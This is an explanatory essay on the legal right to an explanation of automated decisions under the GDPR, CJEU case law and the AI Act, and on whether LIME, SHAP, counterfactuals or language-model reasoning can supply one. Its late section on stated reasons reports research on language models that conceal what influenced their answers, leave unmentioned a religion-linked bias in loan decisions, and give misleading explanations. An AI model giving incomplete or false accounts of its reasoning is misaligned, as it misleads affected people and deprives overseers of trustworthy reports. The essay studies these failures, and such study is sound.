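In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that the right did not exist. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. A notice under Article 13 or 14 comes before the decision, so it can only describe the system in general. They thought Article 15 required nothing more, because it uses the same words. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the explanation in the binding text, but the final law mentions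 it only in a recital.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person affected, who needs it to exercise other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and particular explanations differ so much. If a system always gives the same output for the same data, anyone who has their own data and a complete account of the system can work out why they got their result.

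The sceptics' best argument was that the three articles have identical wording. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, answers that requesting information under Article 15 would be pointless if the controller could just repeat its earlier general notice. The controller also knows more after the decision, so it can be more specific.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled most of the dispute in two cases about credit scores. The first was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

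A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA said that its business partners made the decisions, not the agency itself.

If the Court had accepted this argument, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the agency had not refused the loan and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects.

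After this ruling, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off each result. But the judgment gives no percentage, and it is unclear whether a score still plays a "determining role" if staff overrule it in, for example, one case in ten.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

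In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, so CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the new court thought she should receive at least:

- the personal data used for each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had given her for each factor; and
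- the ranges within which different data counted as the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15 contains a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The Court's main reason, close to that of Selbst and Powles, was that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

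The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The system's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining it. For a credit profile like CK's, the CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how, but press releases are not binding.

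The CJEU also rejected Austria's blanket rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria has not repealed the rule, but its courts and authorities may no longer apply it, according to datenschutz notizen, a data protection blog.

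### Whether the ruling makes decisions harder to contest

This ruling led Metikoš, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, to worry about explanations that merely calm people. If people do not receive technical information, they depend on what the controller chooses to tell them. Post-hoc methods can also produce several contradictory explanations of the same model (the Rashomon effect), and the person has no way of knowing which to believe. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR does not provide "a right to an accurate explanation". Companies can also use the procedure for trade secrets to delay while overworked authorities consider the matter. Another article on the ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory*, makes a similar case.

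Part of this criticism goes too far. The CJEU held that a formula is insufficient by itself but did not forbid controllers to supply one along with a readable explanation. Radtke thinks national courts can still order limited disclosure of an algorithm if they need it to assess what the controller has said, for example by letting only the judge see it. People also have a legal right to an accurate explanation, because the words "actually applied" exclude a false one, which does not describe what the controller did. The Court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the real assessment had come about if it differed from the result sent to CK.

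Enforcing that right is much harder. CK could see that something was wrong because the company described her as a good credit risk after the operator had turned her down as a bad one. If the company had sent her a plausible but false reason for the refusal, she might never have noticed. The expert's list would have helped her check, but the Court did not require it. Metikoš is also right to worry about delay. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Enforcement therefore depends largely on data protection authorities, which can demand a company's records and could test whether its explanation is true.

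### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not include a right to an explanation. The Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong decisions, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). The final Act includes the right, and the table sets out its elements, following the Commission's online text, *Article 86*, from the AI Act Service Desk. The description of the infrastructure exception comes from the law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*.

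| Element | Meaning |
|---|---|
| An affected person | Anyone subject to the decision, whether or not they used the system themselves |
| A decision by the deployer based on the system's output | A person may take the decision, as long as the output forms a basis for it |
| A high-risk system listed in Annex III | Systems in fields such as employment, education, public benefits and migration, but not safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
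| Legal or similarly significant effects | Nearly the same test as in Article 22 of the GDPR |
| An adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights | The person must consider that the decision has this impact |
| Clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer | These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Exceptions | EU law, or national law that complies with it, may remove or restrict the right |
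| Priority of other EU law | Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right |

Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR because it includes those in which people play a real part. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body that uses an algorithm to identify people who may have committed fraud, and whose officials then investigate them. The GDPR right may not apply unless the algorithm plays a determining role. Under Article 86, the public body would have to explain what the algorithm contributed.

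Article 86 does not itself entitle the affected person to a human review or a new decision. They have to use another route, such as an appeal under national law or a complaint to the authority that supervises AI products. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation should therefore contain enough detail to reveal breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight. It also recommends that deployers who refuse an explanation give reasons within a short, fixed time, whereas Article 86 sets no deadline.

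Providers can also weaken the right by using the Act's exemptions to take a system out of the high-risk category. AlgoSoc fears they will do this too freely. However, the Act does not allow exemptions for systems that profile people, which should limit the danger for programs that score individuals.

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 adds under the priority rule. Radtke believes that almost every AI decision about a person already falls under the GDPR, so Article 86 will mainly add information about the system's role. AlgoSoc expects many partly automated decisions to remain outside the GDPR. AlgoSoc's view seems more convincing, because the SCHUFA ruling extended Article 22 of the GDPR only to scores that others rely on heavily.

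The CJEU has not yet interpreted Article 86. BEUC, a consumer group, wants the court to apply the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case. A post on Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, also predicts that courts will take that ruling into account. Lawyers who represented Dun & Bradstreet co-wrote the post. Since consumer advocates and the company's own lawyers agree, the standard will probably carry over. Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the classification rules but not Article 86, deployers could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

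### Helena's application for home care

Suppose that Helena, who is 76 and recovering from a stroke, asks her city to pay for care at home. A program scores each applicant, and those with at least 50 points qualify. Helena gets 40 and the city refuses her. The program calculates the score by:

- adding 15 points for each daily task that the applicant cannot do alone;
- adding 10 points for each hospital stay in the past year; and
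- subtracting 15 points if a close relative lives within ten kilometres.

Helena's file lists three tasks, one hospital stay and a daughter living nearby, so her score is 45 + 10 − 15 = 40. But her daughter moved to Canada last year and nobody updated the file. With the correct information, Helena would have scored 55 and received care.

The city could explain the refusal in several ways:

| Type of explanation | What the city tells Helena | What she learns | What she still does not know |
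|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | S = 15t + 10h − 15r, and the threshold is 50 | Almost nothing, because nobody has told her what the letters mean | Which facts the city used |
| Main factors | The score depends on daily tasks, hospital stays and family support | Family support matters, which may make her think of her daughter | What the file says about her daughter, and whether it changed the outcome |
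| Counterfactual | She would have scored 55 and qualified if no close relative lived nearby | The fact that cost her the care, which she knows to be wrong | How the rest of the score works |

The counterfactual is the most useful explanation here, but only because the city chose one that pointed to the mistake. It could have told Helena, just as truthfully, that she would have qualified if she had been unable to do a fourth task, and she would have learned nothing about the mistake. She should therefore also ask for the data in her file, which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to see whether or not the decision was automated.

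If the city defined the letters and gave Helena her own values, the formula would be the best explanation. She could check the arithmetic, find the mistake and see how each fact affected the score. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, and this one is short. Helena could not check a large neural network's output in the same way.

Helena may also want to argue that the city should not subtract points for a relative who might be unwilling or too ill to help. A counterfactual would give her a starting point, but she would need an explanation of the principles behind the score to learn whether the program checks that relatives can help and why the city adopted the rule.

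Which law helps Helena depends on how the city's caseworkers use the score. If they refuse almost everyone below 50 points, the score probably counts as an automated decision under the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA, and Helena can then demand an explanation under the GDPR. The city also needs a legal basis for using the program. Because the score uses health data, the city must also have either Helena's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

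If the caseworkers visit applicants at home and often depart from the score, the decision is no longer solely automated. Helena would then have to rely on Article 86, which covers her case because Annex III includes access to public benefits. The city would have to tell her how the score and the visit each contributed to the refusal, even though a person made the decision. But Helena would lose the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions, including human intervention, and would need to appeal under national law.

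### Diagnosis by a medical device

Suppose also that, after Helena's stroke, the hospital used AI software to read her brain scan, and the software classified the damage as mild. That classification may affect her treatment far more than the city's score affects her care, yet Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation. Article 86 covers only the systems in Annex III, and this software is high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I.

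The division between the two annexes gives patients an oddly uneven right to an explanation. Annex III includes systems that decide who is eligible for public healthcare services and systems that prioritise emergency patients. A patient could therefore ask for an explanation of her place in the emergency queue, but not of how software read her scan.

The GDPR will not usually fill this gap. If a radiologist examines the scan and reaches her own conclusion, the diagnosis is not solely automated. Helena's case would be stronger if the radiologist almost always accepted the software's result, and stronger still if no doctor looked at scans the software had marked as normal. In SCHUFA, the CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a probability score, and a missed diagnosis can have a significant effect. But the Court was also worried that neither of the two organisations involved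 would be answerable. That concern is weaker when one hospital both runs the software and treats the patient, so it is uncertain how far the ruling would help Helena.

Helena can still use Article 15 to obtain the personal data in her medical record, including any result the software produced about her. She would then know the result, but not the reason for it. That may not help her much with her home care application. If the city's program had used the hospital's classification, the city could explain that mild damage had lowered her score, but not why the software had classified the damage as mild.

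The reasons for treating medical devices differently do not justify excluding them from Article 86 altogether. Those reasons are that manufacturers must show that their devices are safe, doctors can discuss a diagnosis with the patient, and the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry cared less about explanations in medicine than in criminal justice. The hospital could still tell Helena that software had read her scan, what it had found and whether a doctor had checked the result. This would not require a less accurate model, and the hospital should have the information already.

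### The Council of Europe and the United Kingdom

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Article 14 applies to systems that could significantly affect human rights, rather than to systems listed in annexes. States must make sure that organisations document relevant information about these systems and, where appropriate, that affected people receive it. The information must be enough for people to contest decisions that the system made or substantially influenced, and they must have an effective way to complain to an authority. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose human rights are significantly affected, and asks states to try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

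In principle, Article 14 could cover a diagnosis by a medical device. However, the convention places its duties on the states that join it and gives those states considerable freedom in how to carry them out. Helena could not use the convention itself to demand an explanation from the hospital and would need a national law that put it into effect.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely remain for health and other sensitive data, so a score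 like Helena's would still face stricter rules.

UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". This raises much the same question as SCHUFA, since a bank employee who approves every recommendation may not be meaningfully involved. British courts may consider the CJEU's two rulings but do not have to follow them, because both came after the UK had left the EU. The UK has no equivalent of Article 86, so people affected by partly automated decisions must rely on general rights of access to their data or on other areas of law, such as a public authority's duty to give reasons.

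### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may also change Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, separately from the AI Act amendments already in force. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may take them. Under the proposal, an automated decision could also be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

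The member states seem to have rejected this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to Article 22's structure appeared to be gone from the first compromise text of the Council, which represents national governments. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White describes that position's main amendments to the GDPR in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and mentions none to Article 22. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that, and the existing Article 22 remains in force until they agree on a new law.

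Even if Article 22 survives unchanged, explanations could become harder to obtain. People claim them by making access requests under Article 15, and the Council wants to let companies refuse unfounded or excessive requests more easily. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that the Council's press release leaves unclear how far this would go. The Commission's original proposal would have allowed refusals when people abused the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and a company might argue that this has little to do with data protection.

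## Whether explainable-AI methods can supply what the law requires

Helena's city could explain her refusal with a short formula because only three facts went into her score. If a neural network with hundreds of inputs had produced the score, no such formula would exist, but the city might still have to explain the principles it "actually applied" to her data. To find them, it could try the two main kinds of explainable-AI method. Feature attribution divides responsibility for one output among the model's inputs, while counterfactual methods search for changes that would have reversed the result. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, add another possibility because they can write out reasons for their own answers.

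### LIME

LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, treats a model as a black box and studies how it behaves around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use the example of a model that predicts that a patient has flu. To explain the prediction, LIME:

1. describes the patient as a list of facts that are either present or absent, such as sneezing and headache;
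2. makes thousands of altered copies of the patient, each with some of the facts removed;
3. runs the model on every copy and records its predictions;
4. gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real patient; and
5. fits a simple formula to the weighted predictions, in which a few facts each add or subtract something.

The numbers in that formula are the explanation. They might show that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it. A doctor could compare this with what she knows about flu.

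LIME looks for the formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g approximates the model f near this patient, π defines what "near" means, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The user must choose π and the number of facts allowed. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, so they aim only for faithfulness near the case. Even that may be impossible if the model behaves too irregularly for a simple formula to approximate.

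### SHAP and the Shapley value

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) points out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature. It proposes SHAP, which calculates those numbers with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among the players who earned it.

SHAP starts with a model that knows nothing about the person and reveals the person's features one at a time. Each time, it notes how much the output changes. Because the change can depend on which features the model already knows, SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of feature i is:

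φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of this form, the one SHAP uses, has three desirable properties: the shares and the starting value add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three, so SHAP has the better mathematical foundation.

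Most models cannot run if a value such as a person's age or income is missing, so SHAP has to fill the gap with values from elsewhere, usually a reference group of other people. The theorem guarantees a single answer only after someone has chosen that group.

### How the baseline changes the explanation

Suppose a police risk model calculates a score of 10 × a × b, where a is 1 if the person has been arrested before and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the person lives in a certain district and 0 otherwise. A man who has been arrested before and lives in the district scores 10, while anyone who does not meet both conditions scores 0.

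To explain the man's score, the police compare him with a baseline, which here is a single imaginary person. The model uses this person's values wherever the man's have not yet been entered. The table shows the model's output as the man's real values replace the imaginary person's.

| What the model knows about the man | Baseline (0,0): no arrest, lives elsewhere | Baseline (1,0): earlier arrest, lives elsewhere |
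|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Only his arrest record (a) | 0 | 0 |
| Only his district (b) | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

With two features there are only two orders, so each counts for half. Against the baseline (0,0), a feature adds nothing if it comes first and 10 if it comes second:

- a gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 0) = 5
- b gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 0) = 5

Against the baseline (1,0), the arrest record never changes anything, because the baseline person has one too:

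- a gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 10) = 0
- b gets ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 0) = 10

Both calculations are correct, and in both the shares add up to 10. They differ because one compares the man with somebody who has neither feature, and the other compares him with somebody who also has an arrest record. A man who received only the shares would conclude from the first that his record mattered as much as his address, and from the second that it did not matter at all. Whoever picks the baseline therefore shapes the explanation. If the police do not want to discuss the district, they can use the baseline (0,1), which gives the arrest record all 10 points and the district none.

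The same thing can happen with a formula as simple as Helena's. For a formula that only adds and subtracts, and treating its features as independent, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the person's value and the reference group's average. The daughter in Helena's file gets a share of −15 if the city compares Helena with applicants who have no close relative nearby, but 0 if it compares her with applicants who all have one. In the second case, the explanation would be calculated correctly but would omit the mistake that left Helena without care, and the city could defend its choice by saying it compared her with similar applicants.

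### Counterfactual methods

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce a different result, then reports that change. The designer must define "smallest", for example by deciding whether €1,000 more income is a bigger change than another year in the same job. The designer may also rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. Some programs, including DiCE, return several different counterfactuals for the same person.

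A single case can have many counterfactuals. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 for each individual in a German credit dataset with 20 features. A bank could choose any of them, and every one would be true of its model.

Counterfactual explanations also depend on which model the bank built. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the same credit data and chose a typical person on whom both models agreed. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.

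### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues argue that the freedom to choose among explanations is harmless when everyone wants the most informative one, as when developers look for faults in their own model or a company builds a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. They argue that this freedom defeats the purpose of an explanation when the parties' interests conflict. For example, an applicant who has been refused a loan may use the bank's explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank has a reason to choose one that is hard to challenge.

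Their argument depends on the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. If that is right, an examiner has nothing to compare the bank's explanation with, and the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, and defend each choice as reasonable.

In their experiments, four attribution methods gave markedly different explanations of the same model's prediction about the same person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain them differently even where they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels, which had learned nothing about cancer. These examples use small, standard datasets, so they do not show how often such conflicts arise in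 practice. Other researchers have shown that a provider can manipulate explanations.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with access to the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model on her own cases. This is good advice for a regulator. In the police example, she could change only the district, then only the arrest record, and see the score fall from 10 to 0 each time. She would learn that the score of 10 requires both, which she could not learn from either set of SHAP shares.

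Part of the problem comes from dividing a joint effect into separate shares. The police could have said truthfully that the model gives 10 points only to people who both have an arrest record and live in the district. For a model this small, that is a complete statement of the principles applied. A large neural network can rarely be described completely in so few words, so the argument is strongest for such networks.

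The law could also take some of these choices away from the provider by requiring it to disclose the baseline, or by letting the affected person choose which facts to change. Helena could then ask what her score would be without a relative nearby, instead of relying on the city to pick the right counterfactual. Neither Article 15 of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act expressly gives her that right, but a court that wanted explanations to help people challenge decisions effectively could reasonably order such a test.

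Bordt and colleagues wrote while the AI Act was still a draft and before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling on credit scores. They warned that post-hoc methods could not satisfy a strict duty to explain, so such a duty would rule out black-box models and leave only interpretable models of the kind Rudin recommends. In that ruling, the CJEU did not go that far, but it refused to accept complexity as an excuse, so a bank that cannot find out which principles its model applied to a customer is in a weak legal position.

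Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as partly cooperative, but that can change if an injured patient sues, because the hospital then has its own reasons to prefer one explanation to another.

### Rating ten methods against the AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) examines which methods best fit the Act. It rates ten methods, including LIME, SHAP and DiCE, from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and identifies which properties the Act requires in Article 11 (technical documentation), Articles 13 and 14 (instructions for use and human oversight) and Article 86 (explanations for affected people).

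For Article 86 they grouped the relevant properties under three headings and averaged the results. SHAP came first:

| Heading | SHAP's ratings out of 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 5 for including only features that matter, 5 for leaving out none that matter | 1.0 |
| Robustness | 4 for stability between similar cases, 4 for resisting manipulation | 0.8 |
| Complexity | 3 for using few features | 0.6 |
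| Mean | | 0.8 |

SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76. For Article 86, the order of the next four methods means little, because applying the same calculation to the published ratings puts them all between 0.66 and 0.68. LIME gets only 0.4, mainly because its random copies can produce different explanations on different runs. Ribeiro and colleagues had considered LIME fairly robust to that kind of noise.

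The figures are less exact than they look. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT to estimate the ratings, then revised every one using the research literature. The ratings are therefore expert judgments, not measurements, and compare the ten methods only with each other. Sovrano and colleagues state that a high score does not prove compliance. They found that changing the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking, but they did not report a similar check on the ratings, which are less certain than the weights.

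SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is especially doubtful. With the baseline (1,0), SHAP gave the man's arrest record a share of zero, although he would have scored 0 without it. SHAP can therefore leave out a feature that matters. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP is sensitive to the choice of reference group, but their rating hardly reflects this.

No attribution method can meet all of Article 86's requirements, because the deployer must also explain the system's role in the procedure. A SHAP chart could help the city describe the main elements of Helena's score, but it could not show whether the caseworker who visited her gave the score any weight.

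### A language model's stated reasons

A bank could avoid these methods by having a language model assess loan applications and give reasons in plain English. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, but the provider may hide this and show the bank only the answer, sometimes with a short explanation. The chain of thought or the explanation would be easier to read than a table of SHAP shares, but the bank would need to know whether it was true.

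Explainable-AI methods may not be able to supply what the law requires. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate information about how it reached that answer. Asking a model for reasons may also change its decision.

Researchers often test such reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark, for example that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases for the worst model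 and 89.9 per cent for the best.

A customer who sees only the final answer would learn less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched a very similar set of cases for words connected with each hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the reasoning and the visible answer | 32.4% |
| Only the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only the visible answer | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

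A bank that kept only the visible answers would therefore lose most of the evidence that a hint had influenced them. Disclosing the reasoning would help, but would still miss about one case in eight.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. When Young replaced the main method of judging the reasoning with another, the overall rate of acknowledgment rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. For hints about a professor's opinion, it rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, and a model may use the word "professor" without stating that the professor's view decided its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. Researchers cannot settle this by checking the real decision process, because they cannot observe it directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding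 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

An omission can be legally serious even if the rest of the reasoning is true. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on loan, hiring and university admissions decisions. They compared pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic, looking for differences in the results that the reasoning did not explain. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. Where changing the religion reversed the decision, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of cases. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive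 problem for one applicant and an acceptable risk for the other.

The effect is small, and the other six models cited religion too often for Arcuschin and colleagues to count it as hidden. But an applicant whom a bank refused because of their religion could have a discrimination claim in many countries, and the stated reasons would not mention religion. Requiring a model to give reasons does not reliably make it fairer either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that asking 18 models for a rationale did not consistently reduce bias in hiring and may have increased it in some.

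Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They found that several leading models wrote reasoning that people could follow and that contained the steps needed to reach the answer. Such reasoning is useful for finding mistakes in an argument but less useful for finding a hidden reason, because a complete argument about debt and income could still omit that religion influenced the decision.

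Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what it will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles, including patients with possible heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other models then predicted the answers for slightly different profiles, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure was:

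gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour, contrary to the more sceptical view.

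However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues exchanged the men and women, it swerved into the men. An average improvement does little to help a person who receives a misleading explanation, and nothing in the text shows that it is misleading.

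An explanation can also be true and still leave the person no better off. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), Arunkumar V examined how 20 language models explained refusals that fixed rules had produced. In one case, a family applied for public housing in the United States. Its assets were above the limit and it owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The model mentioned only the assets. If the family spent its savings and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

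In 37 per cent of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, no change to the facts cited would have reversed the refusal. The benchmark uses possible combinations of facts rather than real applicants, so this figure is not a rate for any actual benefits office. The strongest models did much better, giving the person enough information to reverse the result in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons. Most of the weaker models also improved when asked for every rule that caused the refusal. A public body should ask for all the reasons in any case, since someone who knows only one may challenge it successfully and still lose the appeal.

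Some researchers hope to avoid relying on a model's own words by reading its internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three such tools. An AI agent predicted whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide something, so the result may reflect how much harder ordinary behaviour is to explain.

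Changing the prompt and running the model again worked much better. In one case, a model misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced the misleading names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one or two dollars.

A bank can use a language model's stated reasons as a first draft of an explanation, but should not treat them as proof of the principles the model applied. Before sending the reasons to a customer, the bank could test them by changing the facts they mention, and sensitive facts they do not mention, and running the model again. This would cost a few dollars for each disputed decision, so cost is not a good reason to skip it.

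### How imperfect explanations expose errors

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether online messages were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94 per cent of unseen messages correctly, which would have persuaded many people to trust it. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" came from the message headers and appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. Because the program had learned a quirk of this data, it would probably have failed elsewhere.

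The accuracy figure could not have revealed this, because the test messages had the same quirk. In other experiments, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME to identify which of two programs would work better on new data, and to improve an unreliable one by removing misleading words. A hospital could use the same method to discover that a diagnostic model relies on patients' identification numbers, which can happen when the numbers correlate with the disease in the training data.

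Bordt and colleagues accept this use, since a developer searching for faults has no reason to choose a flattering explanation. Finding faults also depends much less on the explanation being faithful. When LIME highlights the word "Posting", an engineer can delete it and see whether the predictions change, so a wrong explanation wastes only a few minutes.

The same explanation is much weaker evidence that a model is free of faults. If a bank shows a regulator a SHAP chart in which religion has no share in the decision, the model may ignore religion, or the bank may have compared the applicant only with people of the same faith. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion by changing the applicant's religion in thousands of applications, and a regulator who wants to rule out discrimination would have to do the same.

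## What clinicians and patients must be told about medical AI

A regulator can rerun a model thousands of times, but the radiologist reading Helena's brain scan has only the software's answer, "mild", and whatever the manufacturer has told radiologists about the software. Most of the law on medical AI concerns what manufacturers must tell clinicians, and it leaves clinicians to decide much of what they tell patients.

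### Instructions for use

EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions for use. These state what the device is for, which patients it suits, who should operate it, how well it performs and what risks remain. For AI devices that count as high-risk, the AI Act will add to this list from 2 August 2028. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must also cover:

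- the accuracy that the provider measured in testing and that users can expect, with any known circumstances that could affect it;
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people;
- when appropriate, what input data it needs, or other relevant information about the data used to train and test it;
- where applicable, what deployers need to know to interpret the output; and
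- the measures for human oversight.

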